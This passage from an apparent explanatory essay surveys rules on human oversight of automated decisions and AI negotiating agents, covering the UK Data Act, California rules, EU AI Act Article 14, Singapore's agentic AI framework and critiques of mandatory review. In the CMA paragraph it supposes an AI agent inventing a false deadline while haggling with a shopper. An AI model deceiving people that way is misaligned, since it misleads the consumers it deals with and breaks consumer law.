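The court gave no percentage for "strongly", but it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This suggests that a company that buys software to assess people should count how often its managers overturn negative recommendations, not how often they agree with recommendations overall. A manager who accepts 95% of all recommendations but overturns a third of the refusals is affecting outcomes, but if the manager never overturns a refusal, the recommendation may already be the decision.

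The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made Britain's rule on automated decisions more permissive and its test more explicit. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour). Companies can generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The Act therefore shifts some review from before a decision to after it.

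California's privacy regulations define human involvement in more detail. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the decision counts as automated. From January 2027, businesses that make automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare must give people notice and other rights. A manager who sees only the software's summary would probably not meet the requirements, because they have no other information to analyse.

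Since 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, so a health insurer cannot leave a refusal on those grounds to an algorithm. In the Cigna case, a federal judge reached a similar view based on the wording of the insurer's own plans.

### Which negotiating systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the article's term for over-reliance.

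Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand, because someone can know about the bias and still approve a dangerous command. Article 14 also calls for effective oversight, but it does not require anyone to measure how many bad decisions the reviewers catch.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

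Most commercial negotiators fall outside this list:

| What the software does | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Bargains with companies over maintenance or spare parts | No |
| Haggles over second-hand goods | No |
| Screens job candidates and negotiates their pay | Yes |
| Assesses a person's credit and offers loan terms | Yes |
| Sets an individual's price for life or health insurance | Yes |
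| Bargains over a claim on a home insurance policy | No |

The Act classifies software by its use, not by the sum of money involved. It covers software that screens applicants for a part-time job, but may not cover software that negotiates a $10 million contract for machine parts.

Systems already on the market before the starting date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment showed that replacing one language model with another can change how often the software escalates, but it is unclear whether that counts as a significant change in design.

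### What does guidance on AI agents recommend?

Guidance written for AI agents deals with approval more directly than the statutes do, but it is mostly voluntary. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, including high-stakes actions and irreversible ones such as making a payment. It also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to check regularly that their human oversight works, which goes beyond what Article 14 requires.

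For an automated negotiator, the obvious approval point under this framework is just before it accepts a contract. An organisation would still have to decide how to treat a concession, which isn't binding but is hard to take back.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published advice in 2026 for businesses whose AI agents deal with consumers. A business is responsible for its agent much as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The advice focuses on training the agent to respect consumer law, monitoring it and fixing problems quickly. An agent that invents a deadline while haggling with a shopper could therefore put the business in breach of consumer law, whether or not a person approved the sale.

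### Do any rules set a number?

UETA, the Model Law, the GDPR and the UK Act set no price or confidence level at which software must consult a person. Article 14's only numerical requirement is that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on certain remote biometric identifications. The fixed stock exchange thresholds described earlier halt trading but do not refer a decision to anyone.

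EU payment rules come closest to a numerical trigger. When someone pays online, the payment provider must normally ask for two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. It can skip this for payments of up to €30, as long as the payments since the last check do not exceed either a total of €100 or five in a row.

Providers can also skip the check for larger card payments that look low-risk, if their fraud rates are low enough:

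| Highest payment without the check | Highest permitted fraud rate | Average fraud on a payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The last column multiplies the first two. As in the threshold formulas, software that makes fewer errors may handle larger sums alone, and a provider's limit falls if its fraud rate rises too far. A company could likewise raise its negotiator's authority limit only when audits show a low enough rate of bad deals. However, the checks in the payment rules verify only who is paying, not whether the purchase is a good one.

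### Should the law require human review?

Supporters of mandatory review make two main arguments. The first is accountability, because a named person who must answer for a decision has a reason to take care, and the people affected know whom to hold responsible. The second is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision before someone who can change it. For example, a job candidate may have a good reason for an employment gap that the software gave them no chance to explain.

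Critics doubt that reviewers do what these laws expect of them. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He argues that the policies do harm as a result, because having a reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* adds that better systems may be harder to supervise, since people who trust a system detect fewer of its failures. It criticises Article 14 for ignoring such problems. The final text mentions automation bias, but most of the criticism still applies.

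Critics also argue that requiring human approval can put the blame on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A purchasing manager with 50 approvals to get through in a morning could easily be in this position.

Much of the dispute depends on which kind of review the law requires. The evidence on inattentive reviewers comes mainly from people who check a stream of cases nobody has complained about. Someone who hears an appeal knows that a particular decision is in dispute and has new information from the person it affected. The critics' evidence therefore counts more against routine sign-off than against a right to appeal. But appeals cover only the decisions people challenge, so a company would still need to audit the rest.

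The case for a legal duty is strongest where the company does not bear the cost of its mistakes. Suppose an insurer's software refuses a $350 claim, and a review costs $40. If a wrong refusal costs the insurer nothing, it has no financial reason to review the decision. If the patient's loss is counted, a reliable review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 11% (40/350). The maintenance buyer, by contrast, loses its own money when it overpays, so it already has a reason to set a sensible threshold.

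Requiring an insurer to employ a reviewer does not by itself correct the insurer's incentives, because the insurer still gains nothing when the reviewer overturns a refusal. It will tend to choose the quickest review that satisfies the rule. Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution, which would have to show that the system is suitable and that its form of oversight works before using it. Regulators could apply this to reviewers by requiring companies to plant known errors among real cases and report how many the reviewers catch.
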